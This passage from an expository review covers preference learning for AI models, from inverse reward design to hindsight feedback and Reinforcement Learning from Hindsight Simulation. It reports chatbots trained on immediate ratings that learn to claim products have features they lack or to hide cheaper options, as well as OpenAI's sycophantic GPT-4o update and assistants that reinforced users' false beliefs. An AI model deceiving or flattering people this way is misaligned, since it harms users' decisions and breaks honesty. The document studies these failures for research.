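H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The formula takes the system's uncertainty about Alice's answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain given her true values. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about her values, and she would say yes to a question 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other. Overall, yes and no are equally likely, so H(answer) is 1 bit. Given her true values, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits, so the question is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about her values. If she would answer by tossing a coin under both hypotheses, her answer would be just as unpredictable but would provide no information about her values.

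Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated designers choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each. Small questions, even ones picked at random, did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and picking them by information gain helped substantially more. The test strongly favoured the method, because the simulated designers answered according to the same formula, with the same β of 0.5, that the system used to interpret them. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that β may need tuning in real applications, since the system learns slowly if β is too low and gives each answer too much weight if it is too high.

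The active version doesn't solve the lava problem, because it only asks about behaviour in the training environment. If that environment has no lava, Alice's answers can't reveal how much she minds it. To find out, somebody has to change the environment or mention lava.

Alice could choose the comparisons herself. A system that writes its own yes-or-no questions learns at most one bit per answer on average, because it doesn't have the answer in advance. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) lets the person choose the comparison instead. Since she has the goal in mind, she can pick one that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which is worth two bits. In simulations, a teacher who knew everything the system had learned needed about half as many rounds. The advantage shrank when several teachers took turns, because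 each lost track of what the others had taught. In a study with 101 people, the system did better at the end if it told its teacher some of what it had already learned, selected to correct the teacher's probable misconceptions about it. This is a good reason for a flight assistant to let people volunteer remarks such as "I never fly overnight" as well as answer its questions.

### Hypotheses in ordinary language

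Alice's assistant can learn about overnight flights only because a programmer gave it a feature for them. Language models loosen this restriction because they can write hypotheses in words and estimate how a person would behave if each were true.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a method in which a language model writes 20 hypotheses about someone's taste in restaurants and estimates the probability of each possible action under each hypothesis. A separate calculation then applies Bayes' rule to these estimates. In one test, a simulated diner walks past an open Chinese restaurant until he can see that the Japanese one is closed, and then goes back to the Chinese one. He presumably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Using GPT-4o, the method gave this hypothesis a probability of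 48%. When asked directly for the probabilities, GPT-4o gave it 1%. In a version where the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner turned back anyway, the method correctly gave the same hypothesis only 0.3%.

Another test followed a simulated office worker through four meals. Illness, location or a lack of options kept her from her favourite foods at three of them, and at the other she chose Thai. The method assigned a 37% probability to her true preference, which was for Thai and Indian food. Direct prompting assigned that preference 5%, and assigned 62% to a preference for plain or comforting food. If a town has only one restaurant, every hypothesis predicts that a visitor will eat there, so the likelihoods are equal and the meal gives no evidence about the visitor's taste. Alice's training maps likewise gave no evidence about lava, because they contained none.

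*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao et al., 2026) applies the approach to real people's choices between chatbot responses. The system keeps five weighted hypotheses about a user, for example that she prefers concise implementation details. Whenever she picks a response, a language model scores all the candidates under each hypothesis, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into the probability of her choice. Hypotheses that predicted the choice well gain weight. On past conversations from 50 users in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people in many countries, the system predicted the user's choice 61% of the time after 20 turns, compared with 54% for the best alternative method. On 50 simulated users from another dataset, the figures were 38% and 30%.

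These gains are modest, and they are in predicting choices that people made before finding out whether the responses were useful to them. About half the PRISM turns contained no usable evidence about the user's preferences. Some were greetings, and in others one response was just better than the rest. The system skips such turns, and accuracy fell from 61% to 51% when the researchers removed this filter.

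HyperTrace learns only from choices, while GUIDE (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) also learns from free-form remarks. It keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much an investor cares about dimensions such as risk and fees. When the investor says "I love volatility", a language model scores what the remark implies for each dimension, and the guesses that fit gain weight. If the investor mentions something that no dimension covers, the system can add one during the conversation.

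Tiwari and colleagues had GUIDE recommend one of 75 portfolios to each of five simulated investors, and ran each case 50 times. After one exchange its average regret was 0.28, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for two earlier methods, and after five exchanges it was 0.04. Over longer conversations its recommendations became less stable, and for some investors a simpler version that used only comparison questions ended up with lower regret. The simulated investors valued portfolios by adding up weighted features, which is also how GUIDE models people's values. Tiwari and colleagues haven't yet tested it on people, who may not value portfolios this way.

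*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) found that the language models it tested were bad at holding a whole conversation and forming their own view of the user. The models settled on a few possibilities too early and kept proposing ones that contradicted earlier answers. The paper's method, also called BED-LLM, discards the contradictory hypotheses and picks questions by expected information gain. In games of Twenty Questions about animals, GPT-4o got the answer 45% of the time when it chose its own questions without the method, and 93% of the time with BED-LLM. With the same method for picking questions but without the filter, it got 25%. BED-LLM also asked 200 simulated film viewers five multiple-choice questions each and then recommended ten films. Its recommendations were better than those from plain prompting, even when a different language model played the viewer.

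Newer models may well do better unaided, and developers can also train a model to make the choices a Bayesian reasoner would make. But *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that many beliefs lead to the same choice, so a model can choose correctly without the right beliefs. An explicit list of hypotheses at least lets the user see what the assistant has concluded about her and object if she disagrees.

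### When the true value is not on the list

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a system can learn what is good from verbal feedback alone, without seeing a score. The true hypothesis must be among those the system considers, the system must be able to tell when feedback counts against a hypothesis, and the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one. When these conditions hold, words can be far more informative than ratings. For example, if the task is to find a hidden sequence of four steps with ten options for each, the difficulty grows like 10⁴ = 10,000 when the system hears only whether the whole sequence was right, but like 10 × 4 = 40 when it hears which step went wrong first.

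The conditions are easy to break. Suppose the traveller flies direct when her family is waiting for her and takes the cheap flight when she travels for work, and that each accounts for half her trips. The assistant considers only two hypotheses, that she takes the cheap flight 60% of the time and that she takes it 90% of the time. After 20 trips, ten of them cheap, the evidence favours the 60% hypothesis by (0.6 × 0.4)¹⁰ to (0.9 × 0.1)¹⁰, or about 18,000 to 1. Because the posterior probabilities must add up to 100%, the assistant becomes almost certain of the 60% hypothesis, even though it is also false. It will probably book her a cheap flight with a night in the airport for the next family wedding.

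When the true reward in Mindermann and colleagues' simulations depended on combinations of features but the system considered only simple weighted sums, it became confident and still chose badly in new environments. In the GUIDE experiments, versions that couldn't add dimensions also settled on the wrong weights.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, measured how much accuracy drops when the right hypothesis might be missing. They built an assistant that keeps a changing list of the user's possible goals and ranks them by having a language model compare two at a time. They tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions, with the answers standing in for goals. When the right answer was on the list, the assistant ranked it first every time. When a language model had to write the list and might leave out the right answer,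 accuracy fell to 33%. All the other methods they tried scored between 27% and 37% in that condition, so better ranking did not help much. People's actual goals are presumably harder to list than quiz answers.

One remedy is to add a new hypothesis when none on the list seems to fit. The system in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) does this when its current hypotheses seem to miss what the user needs, or when it remains uncertain for too long, and it drops the least probable one if the list gets too long. This would help the traveller's assistant if the language model generated a hypothesis about family visits, but Gelpí and colleagues warn that the model may generate stereotypes instead.

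### When people don't answer as the model assumes

The likelihood can also be wrong. In the standard choice model, people's mistakes are random, so they tend to cancel out over many choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may make systematic mistakes, which don't cancel out.

Suppose a booking site sorts flights by price and a busy traveller always takes the first one. The assistant assumes that she compared all of them. It considers the two hypotheses from earlier, that she prefers the cheap flight by 2 units or the direct flight by 2. With β at 1, each booking multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers cheap" by 7.4. After three bookings the odds are about 400 to 1, even though her choices reflect only how the site sorts its results. A traveller with false beliefs about the flights would mislead the assistant in a similar way.

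Using a language model to supply the likelihoods doesn't remove this problem. *BALAR* (2026), for example, has a language model estimate how likely each answer to a question would be under each hypothesis. Those estimates rest on the model's assumptions about how people answer questions, which could be wrong about a particular person or about people in general. *QuickLAP* (2025), which learns from a person's remarks and physical corrections together, gives a remark less weight when the language model is unsure what the remark meant. That helps with ambiguous remarks, but not when the model is confident in a wrong interpretation.

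This failure is harder to notice than a missing hypothesis. When the right hypothesis is missing, the others may predict the person's behaviour badly, and a system can watch for that. But "she prefers cheap flights" predicts all of this traveller's bookings, and will keep doing so as long as the site sorts by price. To find the mistake, the assistant would have to reorder the list, or ask her when she gets home whether she had noticed the direct flight.

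## Asking people again after the consequences arrive

The simplest way to learn how a trip went is to ask the traveller when she gets home. Her opinion of an itinerary while booking is *foresight feedback*, which depends on her forecast of the journey. If she is asked again after the wedding, she gives *hindsight feedback*, based on what happened, including her night in the airport. Hindsight feedback is hard to collect from real users because somebody has to choose when to ask, match the outcome to the advice that led to it, and get permission to look at what happened in between. Many people also never answer when asked.

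### Choosing when to ask

The easiest way to decide when to ask again is to set a date. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and surveyed them again two to three weeks later. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Of those who discussed a problem, 76% later said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but by then their well-being was no better than the control group's. Without a control group, the researchers could easily have credited the advice with changes that would have happened anyway. Merely saying yes when asked about following advice probably doesn't mean much either, since 60% of the control group said they had done so too.

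Asking again on a fixed date works better for general questions about well-being than for questions about a flight. Two weeks after booking, the traveller may not have left yet, and one missed dinner would hardly change a well-being score.

Other researchers survey people repeatedly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial of 1,400 Americans that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a challenging one, a neutral one and no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about things like ending a friendship. Surveys during the trial covered what they did with the advice and how satisfying they found their time with other people. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with people feel harder and less rewarding, which ratings of its replies could not have shown.

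Early and late answers can also favour different systems. In a month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared a chatbot that tried to build a relationship with the user with one that avoided doing so. The first lifted people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points more than the second. That advantage shrank with repeated use, and the first chatbot's users had no better psychosocial health. A developer who looked only at how people felt at the end of a conversation would have chosen the relationship-seeking version.

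### Who answers the second question

Suppose 100 people follow some advice and it works for half of them. If 60% of the satisfied people answer a follow-up survey but only 20% of the dissatisfied ones do, the developer receives 30 good reports and 10 bad ones, and the advice appears to work 75% of the time. Surveying more users won't fix this, because dissatisfied people will still be less likely to answer.

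Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, and the dropout rate was similar in every group. Keeping participants is much harder over longer gaps. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) replied. The paper uses a Heckman correction, which models who comes back and adjusts the results for the missing people, but the adjustment depends on how accurate that model is. Of those who replied, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. A pop-up inside the app would have missed all of them, including anyone who left because the advice was bad.

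Researchers can also exclude people deliberately. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They sent three reminders for each session and excluded anyone who missed a session, so their results describe people willing to turn up every day. How competent and useful people found the chatbot depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it used personal information. A second rating can therefore differ from the first just because the person has got used to the system.

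Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants whether they regretted what they had disclosed. The researchers then explained the study to everyone, including those who hadn't finished, and let them have their data permanently removed. That seems a sensible minimum for research that asks people about their relationships, but it isn't enough for a system that tracks what people do afterwards.

### BITE

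Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system, a Chrome extension called BITE that waits for an event, rather than a set date, before asking people again. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, their paper on it, cites Dewey's distinction between immediate judgment and reflective thought.

When someone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model sorts the conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, or into "other". If the conversation fits one of the nine topics, an optional pop-up lets the user rate qualities of the response, such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness, on five-point scales.

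The extension then checks the emails she opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic as an earlier conversation, the extension compares the words in the two using a measure known as Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of different words that appear in both) / (number of different words that appear in either)

If J is above 0.5, BITE treats the email as a sign that she may have acted on the advice. It shows her the original exchange and asks whether it influenced her decision and whether she would rate it differently now.

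At that point it also asks for her browsing history from the time between the conversation and the email. Until then the record of sites, times and page titles stays on her computer, and she decides separately for each event whether to share it. She knows what she is sharing and why, which people rarely do when they accept a general privacy policy during installation. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses.

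Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the matching is crude. A conversation containing 300 different words can't match an email containing 50, because J is at most 50/300, or 0.17, even if the conversation includes every word in the email. The language model that sorts conversations was right 77% of the time in a separate test. Many outcomes, such as sleeping through a dinner, don't produce an email.

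A more basic problem is that the email may come too early. In the designers' example, a student asks ChatGPT about travel destinations, and the second question appears when her booking confirmation arrives. By then she has acted on the advice but hasn't taken the trip. Similarly, the wedding traveller would get the question while she was still pleased about saving $140.

### What eight people can show

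Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which (39%) received both a first and a second rating, on average 44 hours apart. About 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework and only 6% concerned travel. The ratings changed as follows:

| Rating | Times it rose | Times it fell | Average change | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
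| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Only the change in trust reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its p-value of 0.045 means that if ratings didn't systematically change, a difference at least this large would still turn up 4.5% of the time. But there are five tests here, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong by luck would be about 21%.

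For clarity, Gebreegziabher and colleagues probably compared participants' averages instead of individual conversations, because the p-value is 0.068. All 29 changes were downward, and 29 independent observations would have given a p-value far below 0.001. The test gives 0.068 for four observations that all moved the same way. Comparing averages would be the right choice, since one disillusioned user could account for a dozen of the downward revisions. But it means that the evidence comes from eight people at most, however many conversations they had.

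The study also had no comparison group who gave a second rating without a relevant email, so the ratings might have fallen because people learned how things went, because two days had passed, or because they were surveyed repeatedly. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also mention hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it.

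So the study can't show how often people change their minds about AI advice, or by how much. It does show that the system can record some revisions as they happen and that people can often explain them. One participant was confident that ChatGPT had described a workplace policy correctly and told her colleagues about it, and one replied that the policy had been repealed. Another raised his ratings of an answer after reading several papers on the subject. A contractor comparing two texts would probably have missed both revisions.

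These revisions were about facts. In the interviews, people discovered that a policy had changed or that a recipe was confusing, but none of the paper's examples involves somebody getting what they asked for and deciding it wasn't worth wanting. Such cases are unlikely to show up in two days of mostly homework.

### Users who regret it and users who don't

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, looks at conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and does separate mistaken beliefs from mistaken values. It gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him of a false belief, that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him into putting economic needs ahead of the environment when that isn't what he really thinks, or write a public comment for him that doesn't express his view.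 Sharma and colleagues call all three disempowering.

They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Since they usually couldn't see what people did afterwards, they mainly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might have distorted someone's picture of reality, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

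The more relevant analysis used a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. People presumably liked being told they were right or getting a message they could send without editing.

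Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and came back saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this kind of harm got fewer thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users seemed to have taken on a value judgment that wasn't their own.

This result is weaker evidence that hindsight corrects foresight than it seems, because the classifier often recognised these cases by the regret users expressed. People who had just said "you made me do stupid things" would be unlikely to then press thumbs-up. The finding shows that ratings reflect regret when people come back and express it in the same conversation, but not how many people regretted a message and never returned.

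The cases of users who had adopted false beliefs are more troubling. Some believed that intelligence agencies were watching them, or that a dead person was alive and stalking them, and acted on it by ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Most of these users said they still held their beliefs instead of expressing regret, and their conversations still got more thumbs-ups than average. They had lived with the consequences, some of them serious, but hadn't connected those consequences with what Claude told them.

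Hindsight can therefore correct only the harms that people notice. If a user would praise the advice equally whether the conspiracy was real or imaginary, the developer can't tell from her praise which it was. Waiting another month before asking wouldn't help unless something changed her mind. To find the error, somebody would have to check the claim itself or ask another person, such as the partner she left.

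The ratings have other limitations. Anthropic notes that people who leave feedback may not be typical users and are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model would reproduce users' preferences. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and had a reward model choose the best. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Choosing by its scores did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but the reward model didn't correct the problem.

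### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can go wrong when a company uses early ratings both to train a model and to test it. The update combined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it said users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

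OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and both its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. The company judged such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem, so it was unlikely to show that people liked the model for the wrong reasons.

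Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' positive response than to the testers' impressions. It began releasing the model on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday it had decided the model wasn't acceptable and had changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

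Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the trial numbers look good. It also planned an optional early testing stage for users who want to give direct feedback. These changes are sensible and would probably catch another model that flatters people this obviously. But they mostly improve judgments made before release, so OpenAI wouldn't learn from them whether somebody was glad a month later that she had taken ChatGPT's advice.

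That would require the measure of long-term satisfaction that OpenAI promised in its first statement. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measurement of long-term usefulness, but did not explain how. It also said that OpenAI treats people returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This is weak evidence of benefit, since people may return every day because the advice works or because they no longer feel able to decide anything without it.

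### Recommendations that count the cost of the trip

Designers of recommender systems face much the same problem with clicks, which show what attracted someone but not whether she was glad of it later. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose that a system recommending places to go should estimate whether the outing will leave the user better off. They write the net utility of an outing as:

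U = V − C + ε

V is how much the person is expected to enjoy the activity, C is the time and money she spends getting there, and ε covers everything the system can't predict. Ordinary systems rank places mostly by something like V. Uğurel and Yabe's first rule is to recommend a place only if the probability that U is at least zero exceeds some threshold.

Suppose a famous restaurant across town has V = 5 and C = 4, and a nearby café has V = 3 and C = 0.5. If ε follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the restaurant has a 69% chance of being worth the trip and the café has an 89% chance. An ordinary system would suggest the restaurant. With a threshold of 80%, Uğurel and Yabe's system would suggest the café. If nothing passed the threshold, it could make no recommendation.

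Their second rule limits expected regret, which here is the gap in value between the recommended outing and a better one. On average the restaurant is worth 1 and the café 2.5, so the expected regret of recommending the restaurant is at least 1.5. Uğurel and Yabe describe this as a comparison with what the user would have chosen without help, but their formula compares the recommendation with the best activity available, which is a much stricter test. A user who would otherwise have picked somewhere terrible could be grateful for the restaurant and still have regret under the formula.

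The rules apply before the trip, so they rely on forecasts, and Uğurel and Yabe tested them only on simulated travellers. Asking a real traveller afterwards helps with V and C, but, as they point out, nobody can observe what she would have experienced without the recommendation. A company could learn the average effect of its recommendations by randomly withholding some, though Uğurel and Yabe think doing this at scale would raise ethical and commercial concerns. Some field experiments exist, including one they cite by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalised rankings made consumers considerably better off than a uniform list of bestsellers, although some gained much more than others.

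### Training on how things turned out

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want providers of language models to offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in to this mode and could choose whether the assistant should simply carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. They could also overrule the assistant. Those who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. Developers would use the answers first for evaluation, and for training only after validating them.

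Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the obvious. Rating each reply separately would never penalize the repetition.

Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to train AI for long-term outcomes. The one that takes the least work is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, although researchers would first have to show that these features predict good outcomes. The one that takes the most work is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out.

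Between these, developers could train a *value model* to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, and reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that the woman will be glad of the conversation in a month. A comforting reply lowers this to 45%, and a question about what she has observed raises it to 60%. The rewards are −5 and +15, which add up to the overall change of 10 points, so an assistant can't raise its total by making things worse and then fixing them. The value model still has to learn from real outcomes, and somebody has to decide which outcomes count as good.

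The Claude study's finding makes that choice difficult. Anderson and colleagues suggest favouring conversations that end in less regret or greater clarity, but someone newly certain that her coworkers are spying on her may feel no regret and very clear. They also list more accurate beliefs among the outcomes they care about, but measuring those would take more than asking her.

They discuss the objections that follow-ups would be noisy, intrusive or paternalistic. In response, they propose collecting little data, with permission, and explaining any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people. Making the mode optional deals with much of the paternalism but creates a sampling problem, because people who ask an assistant to challenge them are probably not the ones most easily flattered. Developers would also have to wait weeks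 for each answer, which is one reason other researchers have tried simulating the consequences instead.

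## Training on simulated consequences

Instead of waiting for the wedding, a developer can have one language model play the traveller and another predict what happens to her, then have the first evaluate the advice in light of that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned this idea into a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. It works much like RLHF, except that the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. Simulation also lets the developer identify bad advice without a real person having to act on it.

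### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues divide time into two phases. Until time k, a person talks to the assistant. From time k to k+N, she acts and the world responds. The *hindsight value* of what happens to her is:

U = Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k+N

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what she does, and θ is her preferences. The reward r measures how good that moment is for her, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later moments count for less.

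When the conversation ends, the outcome is still unknown, so anyone who judges the advice has to use an expected value. Let z be her state of mind after the conversation, including her beliefs, and let EU(s, z) be her expected utility if the world is really in state s and she acts on z. Then:

foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

expected hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s)

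The distribution b(s | z) is what she believes about the world after the conversation, and P(s) is the simulator's distribution over states of the world. Her state of mind belongs in both formulas because it affects what she does, but in the foresight value it also determines which world she expects to be in. An assistant can change that expectation by talking to her.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the only one in stock has a 20% chance of having it. An 8K television is worth 1 to her, one without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it convinces her that the chance is 95%, she buys the television, and her foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If a simulator uses the correct odds, her expected hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The lie therefore scores 0.9 higher than the truth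 when feedback is given right after the conversation, but 0.6 lower when it is given after a simulated delivery. A bigger exaggeration would score slightly higher still in the immediate feedback, although the television would be the same.

For this to work, the simulator must not have access to the conversation. If its prompt included the chatbot's claim that the television has 8K, it might well predict that an 8K television would arrive. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt, so that a lie can change which television the customer buys but not the features that television has.

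They also argue that a simulator can be inaccurate without corrupting the chatbot's incentives, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. They are right that the chatbot can't change those errors, but it can still steer customers toward whatever the simulator overrates. Suppose the simulator puts the chance of 8K at 60% instead of 20%. Buying the television then has a simulated value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so training rewards the chatbot for talking people into buying it.

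### What the theorem covers

The paper's appendix contains a theorem about how long the simulation has to run. An evaluator who sees N steps of consequences misses everything after that. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the difference in utility between two assistants, measured over N steps, is within

B = γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

of the difference over an unlimited future. The proof just adds up the largest differences that could come after the cut-off. The theorem then puts this error into the standard choice model. The probability that an evaluator prefers outcome A to outcome B′ lies within the range

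σ(β × (R(A) − R(B′) ± B))

where R is the total reward the evaluator has seen, β is how reliably they choose, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula.

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the bound is 18 when N is 0, the case Liang and colleagues identify with ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 0.09 when N is 50. If γ is 0.99, because the person cares almost as much about later steps as about the first ones, the bound doesn't fall to 0.1 until N is roughly 750.

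The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that later rewards count for less, and that the evaluator's errors are random. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also state that they assume the person's preferences are constant and that she can accurately judge the rewards she has received so far. These two assumptions rule out changes of mind and most of the hindsight problems that affect surveys, such as users who never notice the harm.

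The bound also has no term for simulator error. According to the abstract, the theoretical result holds even when the outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world, but that claim rests on the argument about incentives, not the theorem. If the simulator could misjudge the value of each course of events by up to ε, a comparison between two of them could be off by a further 2ε. Running the simulation for longer wouldn't reduce this error and would probably increase it, because mistakes in early steps carry over into later ones.

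### From advice to training

In the main experiment, the assistant is a chatbot for an online shop. Its prompt describes the items for sale, including features that customers can't see. Another language model plays a customer who has a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants to pay as little as possible.

The customer asks the chatbot about the items and then chooses one of three options or buys nothing. To make this decision more reliable, Liang and colleagues have the model playing the customer reason in writing before it answers, and they take the option it gives the highest probability. The customer then learns how the purchase turned out, repeats the process at a second store with a different conversation, and says which store gave better service. In the version with immediate feedback, it compares the stores before it learns what it bought.

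These comparisons then train the chatbot in one of two ways. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. It trains the chatbot to score well on a reward model, in small steps so that no single update changes the chatbot too much. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot to reduce this penalty for each comparison:

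−log σ(β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

Here y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one, π is the probability the chatbot now gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. β controls how closely the chatbot stays to its original probabilities. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket equals log 4 and, with β at 1, the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

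The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each chatbot, used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 other scenarios. All the comparisons came from Llama-3.1-70B, so "RLHF" in these experiments means training on an AI evaluator's immediate judgments.

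### Customers who would have done better to buy nothing

Liang and colleagues score each purchase with a measure they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the item lacks the required feature
- 1 if it has the feature and price doesn't matter to the customer
- if price does matter and the item has the feature, the price of the cheapest item with that feature divided by the price paid

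They tried two kinds of hindsight. With *partial hindsight*, customers learn only about the item they bought, as they usually would in real life. With *oracle hindsight*, they get the full information, including what the other items were like. For Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1, the results were:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
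| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but on average worse off than if they had bought nothing. The problem was worse with PPO than with DPO, probably because PPO lets the chatbot keep trying new responses and find better ways to please an uninformed customer. Hindsight raised utility above zero with both methods. A score of 0.18 is still modest, although even a perfect chatbot would average less than 1 because some scenarios contain no suitable item.

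Liang and colleagues also report better results than RLHF in two other simulated settings, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Both closely resemble the shop. Each restaurant or course has a price and eight attributes, such as fresh pasta or career support, and the description gives each attribute as present, absent or unspecified. So the result doesn't depend on televisions, but all three settings test whether the chatbot tells the truth about a list of features.

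Partial hindsight failed to penalize one kind of deception. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them and costs $950, option B has them and costs $770, and the description of option C doesn't mention them. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight says that only option A qualifies. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and never learns that option B does too. Even the utility formula penalizes the purchase only slightly, since 770/950 is 0.81. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher, but real customers seldom get such information about products they didn't buy.

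### What immediate feedback taught the chatbot

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examined how the chatbots trained on immediate feedback misled people. The researchers took the cheapest item in each of the 1,200 scenarios and varied the information the chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted. When the item lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B said the feature was present 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 21% to 85%.

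The researchers estimated the chatbot's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question. These estimates changed much less than the chatbot's claims did, and the researchers conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. This fits the incentive argument, since the feedback depended on the customer's beliefs and the chatbot learned to change those beliefs.

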